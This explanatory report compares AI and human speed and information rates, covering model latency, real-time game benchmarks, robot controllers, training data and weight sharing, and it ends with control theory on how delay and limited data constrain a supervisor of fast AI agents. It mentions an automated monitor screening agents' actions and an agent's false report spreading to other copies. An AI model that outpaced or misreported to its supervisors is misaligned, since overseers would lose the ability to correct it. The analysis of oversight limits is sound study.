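The large models in the table all write at 50 to 96 tokens a second, or 10 to 20 times as fast as a person reads. The delay before they start answering varies far more. GPT-6 Astra takes 2.6 seconds to begin its answer at low effort and nearly six minutes at maximum effort. The extra effort raises its score on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability from 43 to 57. Even the quickest model in the table needs more than twice as long to produce its first token as a person needs to click a mouse.

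Claude Opus 5.5 takes more than ten minutes to begin answering at its maximum setting. If it reasons at the same speed as it answers, it writes about 59,000 tokens in that time. A person would need about three hours to read them.

Whole tasks take even longer. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* on 23 November, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, took 41.5 minutes per task. Solar Pro 4, a much weaker model from the Korean company Upstage, took more than an hour. For agents, much of the delay comes from working in sequence. According to Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026), each step calls the model again and has to wait for the previous call to finish, so the delays add up.

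AI companies have therefore started to sell faster responses. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as many tokens a second, according to the French business news site Journal du Net. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog at the time that it cost six times the normal price for Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). The premium had shrunk by November, when TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 with up to 2.5 times the normal speed at twice the price. OpenAI offers the same maximum speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

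Specialised chips can run models faster. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. It uses chips from Cerebras, an American company that keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip, where the processor can fetch them much more quickly. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Cerebras promises the same quality as the standard service. Ordinary chips may be catching up. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, ran a model with a trillion weights at over 1,000 tokens a second on a standard server with eight graphics chips, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). These are the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's service may reach 750 tokens a second only in favourable conditions.

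At 750 tokens a second, a model could write 59,000 tokens of reasoning in about 79 seconds instead of ten minutes. The time saved would matter a great deal to someone waiting for a program or a proof, but 79 seconds would still be far too long for catching a falling glass.

### Games that do not wait

In most tests of AI agents, nothing changes while the model reasons. A chess position or a faulty program stays the same until the model has finished. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, removed this pause from three simple video games. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food without hitting anything, and in Overcooked, two players cook soup together. If the model did not choose a move by the deadline, the game continued without it. In Snake, for example, the snake kept going straight.

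Wen and colleagues measured time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on the computer used. The game advanced one step each time the model had written a fixed number of tokens, from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. They tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1, which reasons at length, scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest setting and 0.05 at the fastest. In one game of Snake, it was still planning from a position two steps old, and the outdated plan led the snake into a wall. V3, which answers without long reasoning, always moved in time, but its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones because it didn't look far enough ahead.

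Wen and colleagues then checked the results in real time. R1 produced a token about every 0.047 seconds, so they let the games advance once every six minutes, enough time for about 8,000 tokens. Even at that pace, R1 scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in Overcooked. They did not test people, who ordinarily play Snake at several moves a second. Faster hardware would narrow the gap but not close it, since 8,000 tokens take nearly 11 seconds even at 750 tokens a second.

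Wen and colleagues got better results by running both models together in a system they call AgileThinker. One model plans without interruption while the other reads the first model's unfinished reasoning and chooses a move before each deadline. On the six-minute clock, the system scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked.

Much of the slowness may also come from how companies train models. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model (4 billion weights) to play Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game. One copy learned in games that waited for it, and it lost at least 97% of its reward when they cut the time between steps from 400 tokens to 50. Another copy learned in games that kept running and sent it new observations while it reasoned, with gradually shorter deadlines. It lost only 18% on the kinds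 of task it had practised and 31% on a kind it had not.

Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time to measure each one's effect. In Snake at the shortest deadline, practising in real time raised the score from 0.02 to 0.55, new observations during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually shorter deadlines raised it to 0.85. The trained model also did better than a version that produced moves without reasoning, so a few dozen tokens of reasoning improved play despite the delay. At 150 tokens a second, 50 tokens take a third of a second, close to the time a person needs to choose among several responses. The results come from one small model in two simple games, but they are evidence against the claim that language models are inherently unable to act under time pressure.

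*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests decisions about changing text rather than games, and measures the harm from late decisions separately from the harm from bad ones. For OpenAI's Luna, Terra and Astra models at low effort, perfect judgement would hardly have raised the score, because their decisions came too late. A faster system called Jev scored 6 to 13 points higher, although it was 27 to 38 points less accurate when time did not count. Switching off reasoning helped Terra, which answered 0.77 seconds sooner and remained fairly accurate. Without reasoning, Luna answered 1.13 seconds sooner but was wrong so often that its overall score fell.

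### Trading accuracy for speed

The same trade-off appears when the deadline is a fraction of a second. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights play the fighting game Street Fighter and trade shares in a simulated market. They varied the speed by changing the model's size and the number of bits used to store each weight. Using fewer bits makes a model faster, as the memory limit implies, but less accurate.

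In Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion weights and a response time of 195 milliseconds had the best rating. A model with 1.5 billion weights responded in 142 milliseconds but played badly, and its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second. Kang and colleagues also compressed the 3-billion model in stages and matched each version against the uncompressed original. Light compression made it faster, and it won up to 80% of its matches. Further compression cut its response time from 200 to 178 milliseconds, but its win rate fell to 12.5%. Each pair of models played 40 matches, so chance could explain small differences in win rate, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 32 wins to 5.

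Accuracy mattered more in trading. Kang and colleagues gave each model $10,000 to trade Nvidia and Amazon shares at prices from 5 August 2024. Their 14-billion-parameter model made 17.2% in the day when it took 1.3 seconds to respond, and 26.5% after they compressed it to respond in 0.71 seconds. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.3% when it responded in 0.62 seconds and 12.9% when it responded in 0.39 seconds. The smaller model chose bad trades, and responding faster gave it better access to them.

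These returns are a poor guide to what a language model could earn on a real exchange, because the test covers one day and two shares, and its rules automatically gave faster models better prices. Real trading programs are also much simpler and respond in millionths of a second, so a language model that needs 0.7 seconds would miss most short-lived opportunities. The experiment does show that a given system often has a best speed, beyond which the losses from responding faster outweigh the gains.

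### Conversation

Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in 2009 and found that people in conversation typically begin their reply about 200 milliseconds after the other speaker stops. This is roughly a simple reaction time, even though preparing a single word takes about 600 milliseconds. People reply this quickly by predicting how the other person's sentence will end and preparing their reply while they are still listening.

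A simple voice assistant cannot reply as quickly as people usually do in conversation, because it runs several programs in sequence. One waits for a silence long enough to suggest that the user has finished, another turns the speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. The quickest models that Artificial Analysis timed in November 2026 needed about 0.43 seconds to produce their first token, so the language model alone would take twice as long as the usual gap between human speakers.

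Developers have reduced the delay by training one model to take in and produce sound directly. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that its earlier chain of programs averaged 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, while its new model, GPT-4o, averaged 0.32 seconds and took 0.23 at best. Later that year the French laboratory Kyutai reported about 0.2 seconds for Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time and so does not have to wait for a silence. By the developers' own measurements, AI can match the pace of human conversation, but only with replies that need little or no reasoning beforehand. A voice assistant that reasoned for as long as Claude Opus 5.5 does at its maximum setting would take ten minutes to reply.

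### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

A robot hand that loses its grip has to tighten within a small fraction of a second, long before a large model could reason about it. Several companies therefore combine two models that run at different speeds. Helix, which the American company Figure announced for its humanoid robots in February 2025, has a planner with 7 billion weights that interprets camera images and spoken instructions 7 to 9 times a second. Its controller has only 80 million weights and sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. Nvidia's GR00T N1, released the following month, runs its planner about 10 times a second and its controller about 120 times.

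The planner sends the controller a list of numbers that summarises what the robot sees and what it should do. The controller combines the latest summary with new camera images and sensor readings, without waiting for the next one. In Helix, it sends about 25 commands for each update of the plan. The robot can therefore steady a slipping cup at once, but if it is reaching for the wrong cup, it will continue until the planner corrects the mistake. AgileThinker divides its work in a similar way, and Zheng and Meister describe a similar division in people, between a fast outer brain and a slow inner one.

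An AI system can act many times a second and still react no faster than a person. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, runs a large model in a data centre and a smaller one on the robot. It takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a new camera image into movement, slightly longer than a person takes to react by clicking a mouse. But it sends commands in batches, so the robot receives 50 a second and moves continuously.

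These rates also limit what a human supervisor can do. Helix sends more than 40 commands in the time a person needs for a simple reaction. Nobody could approve each command, so a supervisor would have to judge the plan or set limits on force and speed beforehand.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Programs built for a single task can be much faster than language models. In 2018 and 2019, two such programs became good enough at video games to challenge professional players. Their developers slowed them down because they wanted to test strategy, and winning by clicking faster than any human can would be little evidence of strategic skill.

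DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player manages an economy and commands an army of many units. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to nil each. According to DeepMind, AlphaStar took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed and made about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better strategy, not speed.

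Critics objected that AlphaStar's average speed did not show how fast it acted at the moments that mattered. Professional players make many redundant clicks to keep their hands moving, whereas nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had a purpose, and it never missed its target. In battles it peaked at more than 1,000 actions a minute and directed groups of soldiers on several sides of an enemy at once. DeepMind had capped it at an average of 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions, but AlphaStar could still make most of those 50 within a single second when a fight was being decided.

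AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around it. Komincz won a later game against a version that had to move the camera too. DeepMind had trained that version for only about a week, so its defeat doesn't establish how much the wider view helped.

DeepMind tightened the rules for the version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* later in 2019. This version used a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events. Wünsch, who advised DeepMind on the limits, considered them fair. Under these rules AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. The limits brought it closer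 to human speed, but it could still make its 22 actions in a burst and place each one exactly.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, using a separate copy of the program to control each character on its team. Each copy chose an action on every fourth frame of a game that ran at 30 frames a second, so it could take at most 7.5 actions a second. In 2018 OpenAI lengthened the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to a person's, and reported no visible change in how well it played. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to nil.

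OpenAI attributed the success of its game-playing system to teamwork and long-term planning. Sceptics pointed out that the system received the positions and health of all visible characters as exact numbers, directly from the game. A human player must find the same facts on a crowded screen, at some tens of bits a second, and judge by eye whether an opponent is within range. Equal reaction times do not remove that advantage, because a 200-millisecond delay postpones each observation without reducing the information in it.

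## How much AI systems read, remember and share

### Training text and a child's words

A language model learns mainly from its training corpus, a large collection of text that the developer uses to adjust the model's weights. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for about a decade, estimated that the corpora of the biggest language models contain about 10 trillion tokens, or 7.5 trillion words. By his calculation, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much. Some corpora are now larger. The Chinese technology company Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

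Children learn to talk from far fewer words. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, a review of research on how children acquire grammar, assumes that a child hears speech for eight hours a day between the ages of 1 and 5. At 3,600 words an hour, the average in the Manchester corpus of recordings, that comes to about 42 million words. The number varies widely between families. Frank (2023) gives a lower bound of 6 million words by the age of 5, for a child who hears little speech, and a rough upper bound of 400 million by the age of 20, for someone who also reads. LeCun's 7.5 trillion words are about 180,000 times the 42 million estimate and nearly 19,000 times Frank's upper bound.

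Models seem to need so much text partly because they learn less from each word. Frank points out that a child who has heard little language can still learn the rules of a new board game, whereas models trained on a human-sized amount of text produce at best incoherent continuations. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on roughly as many words as a child hears. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even its most impressive entries had yet to master basic questions, which children can ask and understand by the age of 2. The models had an advantage over children, because the rules limited the size of the training set but not how many times a model could go through it.

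A model cannot store all of its training text either. At about four bytes a token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, or 5 terabytes if software could compress them to Shannon's estimate of 1 bit a character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. Even if its weights held nothing else, the model could therefore store less than a third of the compressed text word for word.

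### A million tokens at once

A model can refer to the exact wording of a text while the text is in its context window, which is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window holds the user's prompt, any attached documents and whatever the model has written so far. The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 238 words a minute about 52 hours, or six and a half working days. In Epoch AI's timing tests, GPT-6.1 Sol started to answer an 850,000-token prompt after 15 seconds. A person would need about 45 hours to read that prompt, roughly 10,000 times as long.

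A model that accepts a long text may still use it badly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding linked items hidden in the text, picking out the passages that answer a question, learning from labelled examples and understanding a software project. For most abilities, the study averaged each model's scores across input lengths, both up to 128,000 tokens and up to a million. Extending the range to a million tokens lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, but the best models' scores fell much less.

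| Model | Score, 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Score, 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

The fall at great lengths is larger than these figures suggest, because the second score includes the shorter texts as well. On the task of finding linked items, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0 over the shorter range and 49.7 over the longer one. Lengths up to 128,000 tokens make up about 12% of the longer range, so its average score on longer texts must have been about 45:

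(49.7 − 0.118 × 85.0) / 0.882 ≈ 45

The same model scored 98 at learning from examples over the full range, so a long context weakens some abilities more than others. Many models also held up fairly well at understanding software projects.

When an input was too long for a model's window, the testing software cut out the middle, and the model had to answer without it. This accounts for part of the 24.3% loss, so the figure doesn't only measure how well models use the text they receive. Models that reason before answering tended to lose less. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models in the test lost under 25%, while the models that don't reason first lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. Huang and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since developers also trained the two groups differently.

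Accuracy can start to fall well before the input reaches a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared how well 26 models answered questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median fall in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, although one model got no worse. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about people or things that the documents did not mention. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one.

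How well a model handles a long text depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn new material from its context and apply it. Most models solved 25 to 35% of the tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material and 5 to 10% of those with more than 32,000, but the longer material was also harder to learn. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) made its tasks harder while keeping its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens. Leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's score fell sharply as the difficulty rose. Seeing a model find one fact in a long file is therefore little evidence that it can answer a harder question about the same file.

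These tests cover models from the first half of 2026 and earlier. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists November tests of newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks, so the best models may now handle long texts better. People also forget much of what they read over 52 hours, though they can take notes and turn back to a page. A model that misses half of the hidden items in a million tokens still searches the text in less time than a person needs to read its first page.

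### LeCun's comparison with a child's eyes

LeCun's point in adding up all that text was that it is too little. He argues that text is too scarce, and carries too little data per second, to teach a machine how the world works, and that a young child takes in more data than the biggest language models just by looking around. The version of his calculation that Le reproduces is:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 s × 2 eyes × 1 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

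LeCun estimated the text at about 10¹³ bytes and concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data. He rounded these figures loosely. Ten trillion tokens at his figure of 2 bytes each come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gives a ratio of 58. An English token stored as ordinary text takes up about 4 bytes, which lowers the ratio to 29.

More recently he has made a weaker claim. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. With the same waking hours and number of fibres as before, each fibre would carry just under 1 byte a second instead of 10.

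Published estimates of the optic nerve's capacity give some support to both rates. Ten bytes a second from each of a million fibres is 80 million bits a second, close to the 100 million that Zheng and Meister give as the nerve's limit. One byte a second gives 8 million, close to the estimate of 10 million that Xie and Alanwar report. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens take up about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so a four-year-old's visual input is between 0.8 and 8 times as large. LeCun is right that a child's raw input is comparable in size to a modern text corpus, but whether it is larger depends on which estimate of the nerve's capacity is correct.

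LeCun's figures are consistent with the finding that people handle only tens of bits a second, because he counts the data reaching the brain, while Zheng and Meister count the information expressed in a person's actions. At 10 bits a second, a person would handle 72 million bytes in 16,000 waking hours, less than a millionth of even LeCun's lower figure. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Text is less repetitive, but compressing it to 1 bit per character would still shrink it to about an eighth of its size.

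LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a system can learn from redundant data by predicting one part of it from another. He favours JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract description of a scene instead of every pixel. The description leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. If this is the right way to learn from video, a good system would discard most of the bytes in his comparison.

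In another objection, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the comparison should also include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that developers use to train their models. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. The number of bytes a person has seen is therefore a poor guide to how much she understands, although vision may well be an efficient way to learn about the physical world.

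### Many copies from one set of weights

A developer can copy a model's weights like any other file, but nobody can copy what a person has learned from one brain to another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 terabytes would take about two minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. The recipient could then run a model with the same abilities, whereas a hospital that needs a second surgeon has to wait years while someone trains one.

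Many agents can share one set of weights, because the weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use. At each step, the chip fetches a block of weights and applies it to the newest token of, say, 50 conversations before it fetches the next block. When people speak of many copies of a model, they often mean the same weights applied to different texts. Each conversation keeps its own context and the stored results computed from it. These results take up more memory as the context grows, so a chip that can serve 50 agents with short contexts may have room for only a few with very long ones.

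Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that many ran around the clock, they worked as many hours each day as 90,000 people on eight-hour days. An automated monitor screened the agents' actions before they took effect. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which is over 370 a second, or about one every 80 seconds per agent.

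These are Anthropic's own figures, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. Anthropic judged that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision and did none of it fully autonomously.

### Hinton's argument about sharing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is impressed by how well digital copies can share what they learn. He compared digital and biological intelligence in a July 2023 keynote lecture, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, and again in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023). In the second, he explains that any suitable digital computer can run the same model in the same way. A system that relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, as a brain does, loses what it has learned when that hardware dies. Before then, it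 can pass on its knowledge only by getting a younger system to imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

Digital copies can share knowledge directly. A developer starts with thousands of copies that have identical weights and gives each one different data. Each copy calculates how to change every weight so as to improve its predictions on its own data. The copies then exchange these changes, and all of them apply the average:

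Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

Here N is the number of copies, Δw₁ is the change that the first copy calculated for a given weight, and Δw is the change that every copy makes. If three copies calculate changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, all three raise the weight by 0.1. They remain identical, so they can repeat the process with new data, and each one benefits from data that only the others received. In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time.

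People share what they know mostly in sentences. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on a Hinton lecture, puts each sentence at about 100 bits. That is reasonable, since 20 five-letter words at 1 bit a letter make 100 bits. A trillion bits would take 10 billion sentences. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a blog post about Hinton's ideas, says that people can pass on 39 to 60 bits a second through language. At that rate, one person would need 530 to 810 years of nonstop talking to share a trillion bits.

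The lecture notes also give Hinton's example of 10,000 copies that each take a different course. Once they have averaged their changes, every copy knows the material from all the courses. Hinton concluded from this that digital minds are probably superior to human ones, and Kalvapalle (2024) reports that this realisation caused his alarm about AI.

### How much the copies gain

A trillion bits is too high an estimate of the knowledge in each exchange. The copies calculate their changes from the training text, so the changes cannot contain more new information about the world than the text does. If the copies together process 10 million tokens before each exchange, at about 4 bits a token, the text contains 40 million bits, or 400,000 of Hinton's sentences. That is 0.004% of a trillion bits, but a person speaking at 39 bits a second would still need about 12 days to say it.

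Averaging also dilutes what any one copy has learned. If only one of the 10,000 copies is trained on chemistry, and a weight matters only for chemistry, averaging changes that weight by a ten-thousandth of the amount that copy calculated. The copies would need many rounds, or larger steps, before they had all learned chemistry. If they average after every step and each has the same amount of data, the result is the same as if one copy had calculated its change from all the data. Sharing therefore lets a developer train a model on far more data in a given time, but it does not make the model learn more from each example.

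Only copies of the same model can share in this way. *Frontiers of AI*, notes on a talk Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, includes this condition and adds that digital computation needs much more energy than brains do. Anthropic and OpenAI could not usefully average the weights of Claude and GPT-6, because a given weight in one has no counterpart in the other.

Most of this sharing takes place during training. An agent's weights are usually fixed while it works, so if it finds the cause of a software fault, it has this information only in its context. Other agents can use the information only if the first one writes it down and they read it. The developer can later add such discoveries to the weights by training a new version on records of the work.

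Agents that share text lose most of the advantage Hinton describes, but they still communicate faster than people. An agent that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 300 bits a second, more than 20 times the rate at which people take in speech. Other agents can read its message at tens of thousands of tokens a second, and they can all read it at once, as people can with a book.

Errors spread in the same ways. If a model learns an insecure programming habit in training, every copy has it, and one agent's false report can affect the work of all the agents that read it. Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. If five people each overlook a certain kind of fault 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook it in one case in 100,000. Five copies with the same error rate that always fail in the same cases will all overlook it in one case in ten.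 Real copies fall between these extremes, because they work from different prompts and the software picks tokens partly at random. However, a developer can correct a fault once and send the new weights to every copy.

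## What delay and limited information do to a supervisor

### Errors that grow during a delay

Engineers call a process unstable if a small error in it grows unless something corrects it. The larger the error gets, the faster it grows. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is unstable because a nudge sends it rolling further and further away, whereas a ball at the bottom of a bowl is stable because it rolls back. A fire grows this way while it has fuel, and so does a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, until it runs out of machines to infect.

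If an error doubles every T seconds, then during a delay of d seconds it grows by a factor of:

2^(d/T)

Suppose the error's doubling time, T, is 60 seconds. A supervisor who responds in a fifth of a second lets the error grow by 0.2%, one who takes a minute lets it double, and one who takes ten minutes lets it grow to 1,024 times its original size. If a committee spent 73 minutes reading and discussing a report, the error would in theory grow to 2⁷³ times its original size. In practice, the process would run out of fuel, money or machines long before then.

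The error's growth depends on the ratio of the delay d to the doubling time T, so slowing the process helps a supervisor as much as reacting faster. An error that doubles every minute grows 1,024-fold during a ten-minute delay. Halving the delay, or slowing the process so that the error doubles every two minutes, cuts the growth to 32-fold. If the error doubles every 30 seconds, it grows about a million-fold in ten minutes.

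When mistakes accumulate at a constant rate, like the unsold bottles in Wiener's factory, doubling the owner's delay doubles his loss. In an unstable process, errors grow exponentially, so doubling the delay squares the factor by which they grow.

### Correcting an error with old information

Delay also makes corrections less reliable. The simplest way to correct an error is to push against it in proportion to its size, as a helmsman turns the wheel more the further his boat is off course. A supervisor with a delay of d seconds pushes in proportion to the error d seconds ago. At first she pushes too weakly, because the error has grown since then. When the error reaches zero, she still sees the old error and keeps pushing for another d seconds, which creates an error in the opposite direction.

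Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work out when this method fails for a single unstable process:

dy/dt = ρy(t) − ky(t − d)

Here y is the error, ρ is its growth rate (ln 2 / T, or about 0.69/T) and k is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any k greater than ρ works. With a delay, the error dies away only if:

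d < arccos(ρ/k) / √(k² − ρ²)

The right-hand side approaches its maximum of 1/ρ, or about 1.44T, as k falls toward ρ. If the delay is that long or longer, no value of k works. For an error that doubles every minute, the limit is 87 seconds. It drops to 52 seconds if the supervisor pushes twice as hard as the minimum, because a stronger push based on old information overshoots further. Pushing barely hard enough allows a longer delay, but each disturbance then takes a very long time to die away.

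Methods that also use the history of the error and of earlier corrections can tolerate more delay. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives a limit of 2/ρ, or about 2.9T, for the best possible linear controller, if the same controller has to work for every delay from zero up to that limit.

If the length of the delay is known, a controller can do better still by predicting. In the method Kunisch and Rodrigues propose, the controller estimates the present state of the process, allows for the corrections already on their way, and calculates what the state will be when its next correction arrives. It then responds to that predicted state. With a perfect model and no disturbances, this would remove the limit altogether. But any mistake in the estimate grows during the delay just as the error does. If the delay is ten minutes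 and the doubling time is one minute, the mistake in the prediction is 1,024 times the mistake in the estimate. A slow supervisor can therefore keep control if she can predict the process accurately, which is hard when the process is an AI agent choosing its own actions.

### Why short sticks are hard to balance

A stick balanced on a fingertip is an unstable process whose speed depends on its length. The tilt of a one-metre stick doubles about every 0.18 seconds, and that of a 25-centimetre stick about every 0.09 seconds. If the person balancing it responds to both the angle of the stick and the speed at which it is tipping, the shortest stick she can balance is:

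L = ¾gd²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d is her delay. At this length, the delay is about two doubling times. The limit is higher than 1.44 doubling times because she uses the speed as well as the angle.

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) tested this formula on 27 people, who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick. To measure each person's delay, the researchers made the stick disappear for half a second and timed the first large correction after it came back. The average delay was 270 milliseconds, and the equipment added about 122. They then increased the delay by up to 300 milliseconds, in steps of 50, and looked for the shortest stick that each person could keep balanced for 20 seconds at least once in five attempts.

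By the formula, the average person's shortest stick should have been 1.1 metres with no added delay and 3.5 metres with the full 300 milliseconds. Everyone's shortest stick was longer than the formula's minimum, but its length grew roughly with the square of the delay. For 21 of the 27 people, that relationship accounted for more than 85% of the variation.

People probably fell short of the theoretical limit because they misjudged the stick's angle and speed or the force they applied. In the model that Kovacs and colleagues used, someone with a delay of 0.3 seconds can balance a stick as short as 0.7 metres if her corrections are exactly the right strength. If her response to the angle is wrong by 10%, she needs a stick of 1.7 metres, and if it is wrong by 50%, she needs a stick of 6.4 metres. A supervisor has to be more accurate the closer she is to the limit set by her delay.

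The same pattern holds for real sticks. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*, which uses a slightly different model, puts the shortest manageable length at 10 centimetres for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 39 centimetres for 0.2 seconds. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* describes an experiment in which six people tried to balance sticks of 39 and 62 centimetres. After two hours of training, three still could not keep a stick up for more than 20 seconds. The others improved over 14 hours of practice, but practice has limits. By the formula above, balancing a 15-centimetre pencil requires a delay of less than 0.14 seconds, which is barely longer than people need to detect a signal.

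### The data-rate theorem

A supervisor with no delay can still lose control if she receives too little information. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, studies the lowest rate, in bits per unit of time, at which feedback can stabilise a system. For linear systems, in which doubling the error doubles its rate of growth, engineers can calculate this rate exactly.

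Suppose a supervisor knows that an error is between −1 and +1, and that errors double every ten seconds. Ten seconds later, the error could be anywhere between −2 and +2. With one bit of information, she can learn which half of that range the error is in, which narrows the range to its original width. So she needs one bit every ten seconds to keep her uncertainty from growing. If she gets less, she gradually loses track of the error and can't correct it, however quickly she acts.

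Several unstable processes each need their own share. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate R as:

R > 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ

where T₁ to Tₙ are the doubling times in seconds. Engineers usually write it as R > Σ log₂|λ|, where λ is the factor by which an error grows in one time step, and they include only factors greater than 1. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Continuous-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (2022), Nair and Evans proved in 2000 that a controller can stabilise such a system if its data rate exceeds this threshold, and only then. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version.

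Stable processes add nothing to the sum, so a supervisor could in principle look after thousands of them. But one hundred independent processes whose errors double every ten seconds need more than 100 × 1/10 = 10 bits a second, which is all that Zheng and Meister think a person can handle. The requirement would be higher in practice, because the theorem assumes an ideal code that uses no bits for irrelevant information, and a screen full of dials is far from that. On the other hand, processes that always move together count as one.

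If ten supervisors each took ten processes, each supervisor would need only a little over one bit a second. They would not react any sooner, though, so adding supervisors helps with a hundred slow processes but not with one very fast one.

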